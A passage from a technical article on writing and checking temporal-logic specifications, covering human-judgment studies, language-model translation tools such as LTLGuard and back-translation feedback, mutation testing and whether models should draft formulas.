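The formula is probably closer to the intended requirement, since no moving car can stop at the instant it senses a light. The preprint's stop-sign example has the same mismatch, with 0.3 seconds, so a typing error is unlikely. But the third row shows that the formula is too weak. A better rule might be that the car must be standing if it has sensed red throughout the last second. This gives the car time to stop, keeps it stopped while the light is red and lets it go on green, although a car that passes the light within a second of first sensing red still doesn't break the rule.

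The English rule and the formula are both consistent. A realizability check could reveal the problem with the English rule, because a car that is moving when a light turns red has already broken it. The only policy certain to obey that rule is never to drive, which conflicts with the preprint's requirement to reach the parking space by a fixed time. The formula would pass the check, since a car can satisfy it by rolling through red lights in short bursts and still reach its space.

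Another formula in the preprint contains a translation error that a solver can find. The formula is meant to forbid keeping a file open for more than 90 seconds before closing it. Like formula (4), it has an implication under "there exists", here over a time t₂. Any t₂ at least 90 seconds before the present makes the "if" part false and the implication true, so the formula is true on every trace, which a validity check can detect.

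### How well people judge formulas

A solver cannot compare a formula with its author's intention, so a person has to. Papers on temporal logic often claim that people can do this easily because formulas, unlike neural networks, have a clear meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, none of which had tested them on people.

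They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Each case showed a map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification that limited the blue team's plans. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it valid), whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

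Participants were biased towards answering "valid", and did worst when a specification allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred an indented English version to formulas and decision trees. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

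Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications each, with only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Before answering "valid", some participants had to draw three paths that met the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that met it and lost. For one group, a monitor also rejected any path that broke the specification:

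| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, and the figures leave out eight people who gave up. Without the monitor, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

The paths also show why examples can mislead. On invalid specifications, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that met the specification. They could take three winning paths as confirmation, although only a losing path would have settled the question. One participant used an approach that was better in principle, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

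Most participants in both studies were members of the public working in an unfamiliar game for a single session, so engineers who know their own system may do better. But the specifications were small. The longest had 49 symbols in the first study and 97 in the second, far fewer than a set of 37 satellite requirements contains.

### Language models that write formulas

Language models now write many of these formulas. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, combine a small language model with a solver for linear temporal logic:

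1. A program picks the examples most similar to the new requirement from up to 137 sentences with known formulas and adds them to the prompt.
2. The model writes a formula. A grammar filter blocks continuations that would break the syntax.
3. A parser checks the result and returns any error message to the model.
4. The solver checks whether all the formulas can hold together.
5. If they cannot, the program shows the engineer the unsatisfiable core and also gives it to the model, which tries to remove the conflict.

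On 70 test sentences, the best of four small models, without any of this help, wrote a syntactically valid formula in 95.7% of cases and one with the right meaning in 68.5%, so about a quarter of its answers were valid but had the wrong meaning. Putting the grammar into the prompt lowered these figures to 57.1% and 34.2%. Andresel and colleagues test the consistency check separately, on a small collection that includes deliberate conflicts. The check can catch a wrong translation only if that translation conflicts with another formula.

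Step 5 needs care because a conflict may be in the requirements rather than the translation. In the irrigation example, the model could remove the conflict by making the dry spell in W2 one step shorter. The agronomists asked for the longer dry spell, and they will not find out about the change unless someone compares the new formula with their sentence.

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, use no solver. Their program translates each formula back into English, and the user compares the result with what they wanted:

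1. A language model translates the requirement into STL.
2. A second step turns the formula's syntax tree into English. It has no access to the original requirement, so it cannot quietly correct the formula.
3. The user accepts the restatement or explains in English what is wrong with it.
4. The model revises the formula, for at most ten rounds.

For example, a user wants a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model writes F[0,300](closed), which is restated in English as "the blind is closed at some point within 300 seconds." The user objects, and the model replaces F with G.

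Ye and Yin tested this on 500 requirements written by experts, for cars, drones, transport vehicles and smart homes. A third of them were deliberately troublesome, either because they lacked information or because they came with a faulty translation. Language models played the user:

| Model | Right at the first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
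| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

The third column counts formulas that the automatic judge accepted, and a few of these may be wrong. Experts who examined 634 accepted formulas found five that were. On a separate subset, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with specific corrections, but only 89.9% with a message that just said the formula was wrong and to try again.

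Human users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. These figures measure whether users were satisfied, and a careless user may accept a faulty formula. When Ye and Yin made the automatic judge accept faulty formulas 10% of the time, the apparent success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76.0% to 62.5%.

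A consistency check misses mistakes like those in their examples. One model required both brakes to be available when the sentence required at least one. Another was given the requirement that a parking planner become active within two seconds whenever the car reaches the parking zone. It produced G[0,2](zone → active), which applies only during the first two seconds of the trip. The strongest models mostly fail on nested formulas, where every number and signal can be right but attached to the wrong time window.

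These results seem to contradict Siu and colleagues, whose participants did no better with English than with formulas, but the tasks differ. Ye and Yin's users compare a restatement with a sentence they have in mind, while Siu and colleagues' participants had to predict every behaviour that a specification allows. Translating a formula back into English can therefore reveal that it differs from the user's sentence, but is less likely to reveal that the sentence itself allows something dangerous.

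### Traces, mutants and second opinions

A solver can help with that harder task by producing behaviour for people to judge. It returns a trace that satisfies the formula or, if given the formula's negation, one that violates the formula. The engineer decides whether each trace is acceptable without reading the formula. An arbitrary trace is often uninformative, like the empty road that satisfies R1 and R2. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing traces with a small satisfaction margin, since these lie close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

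Mutation testing chooses the traces more systematically. A mutant is a copy of the formula with one small change of a kind that people often make by mistake. STLInspector, a tool by Roehm, Heinz and Mayer, generates such mutants and uses an SMT solver to find signals on which a mutant and the original disagree. The engineer looks at each signal and decides whether it should be allowed. For R1, with a gap of 50 metres except at step 4, the results might be:

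| Change to R1 | Gap at step 4 | Speed from step 4 | R1 | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,2] becomes G[0,2] | 18 | 16, 12, 9 | Holds | Fails |
| d ≤ 20 becomes d ≤ 2 | 18 | 16, 16, 16 | Fails | Holds |
| F[0,2] becomes F[0,3] | 18 | 16, 14, 12, 9 | Fails | Holds |
| v ≤ 10 becomes G[0,3](v ≤ 10) | 18 | 16, 12, 9, 12 | Holds | Fails |

The second row would expose the typing error from the start of this section. If the engineer had written d ≤ 2, the mutant d ≤ 20 would produce the same trace, and the engineer would see the car driving on at 16 with only 18 metres to spare. The last row depends on whether the car may speed up again after one slow second, which the English may not specify. If a mutant is equivalent to the original, the solver returns "unsat" and the engineer has no trace to judge.

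The method finds only mistakes that resemble one of the changes. A requirement that someone forgot altogether has no formula to mutate. The method also depends on a person giving the right verdict, but judging one trace is easier than judging all of them. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from another study, in which people who knew temporal logic matched formulas with single traces. Those people were right more often than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own study, but they also had more training and fewer answers to choose from, so the comparison is loose.

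Two independent formalisations give the solver something else to compare. If two people write φ₁ and φ₂ for the same sentence, the tool asks for a trace on which exactly one of them holds:

(φ₁ and not φ₂) or (φ₂ and not φ₁)

For bounded formulas over discrete steps, checking whether two formulas are equivalent is an ordinary satisfiability query. If the solver returns "unsat", they are equivalent. If it returns "sat", it also gives a trace that satisfies only one of them, and someone can judge whether the requirement should allow it. For the two versions of the traffic rule, the trace might show a car that senses a red light and stops 0.8 seconds later. Cohen and colleagues' system LLMon, which Andresel and colleagues describe, applies the same idea to language models by generating several readings of a requirement and showing the user traces that distinguish them.

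Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both authors may have misread the sentence in the same way. This is a particular risk with repeated answers from one model. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times. The researchers measured correctness separately from how often a model repeated the same formula, because a model can repeat a mistake. Users may also need to choose between formulas less often than expected. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a learning algorithm when the program has two competing formalisations, which happened in only a few cases.

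### Whether to let a language model write the formulas

The best argument for using language models to formalise requirements is that a solver can check only requirements that have been formalised. Formalising the 1,833 Bosch requirements by hand would take trained people an estimated 60 to 90 hours, and many projects have no such people. A strong model drafts a formula in seconds, and in Ye and Yin's test the two best models formalised almost nine in ten requirements correctly at the first attempt. Relying on people is not safe either, since they also wrote faulty formulas in Dokhanchi and colleagues' test.

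The argument against them is that their mistakes look right. If 0.8% of accepted formulas are wrong, as in Ye and Yin's audit, and mistakes are independent, a set of 37 requirements has about a one in four chance of containing at least one mistake. The largest Bosch set, with 701 requirements, would contain five or six. The wrong formulas have already passed one review in English, so a second review of the same kind may well miss them again.

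Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that models should assist with specifications but not have the authority to approve them. They want people to check each generated specification for correct syntax and types, satisfiability, traceability to the system's requirements and agreement with observed behaviour. Of these checks, only traceability addresses the meaning of the original sentence. Agreement with observed behaviour can even make a wrong specification look right, as with version 4 of AP-003c, which agrees perfectly with the autopilot model.

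That division of labour seems right, provided that engineers use some of the time they save to look for traces that the formula allows but they would reject. They should also keep the original sentence next to each formula and review every change that a model makes in response to an unsatisfiable core before accepting it. For rules that fit a template, the model can choose the template and fill in the fields, and a fixed translation can produce the formula. An engineer then checks a few fields instead of a dozen lines of logic, although "if" may still mean something other than the engineer expects. Fuggitti and Chakraborti's tool NL2LTL similarly matches sentences to predefined patterns.
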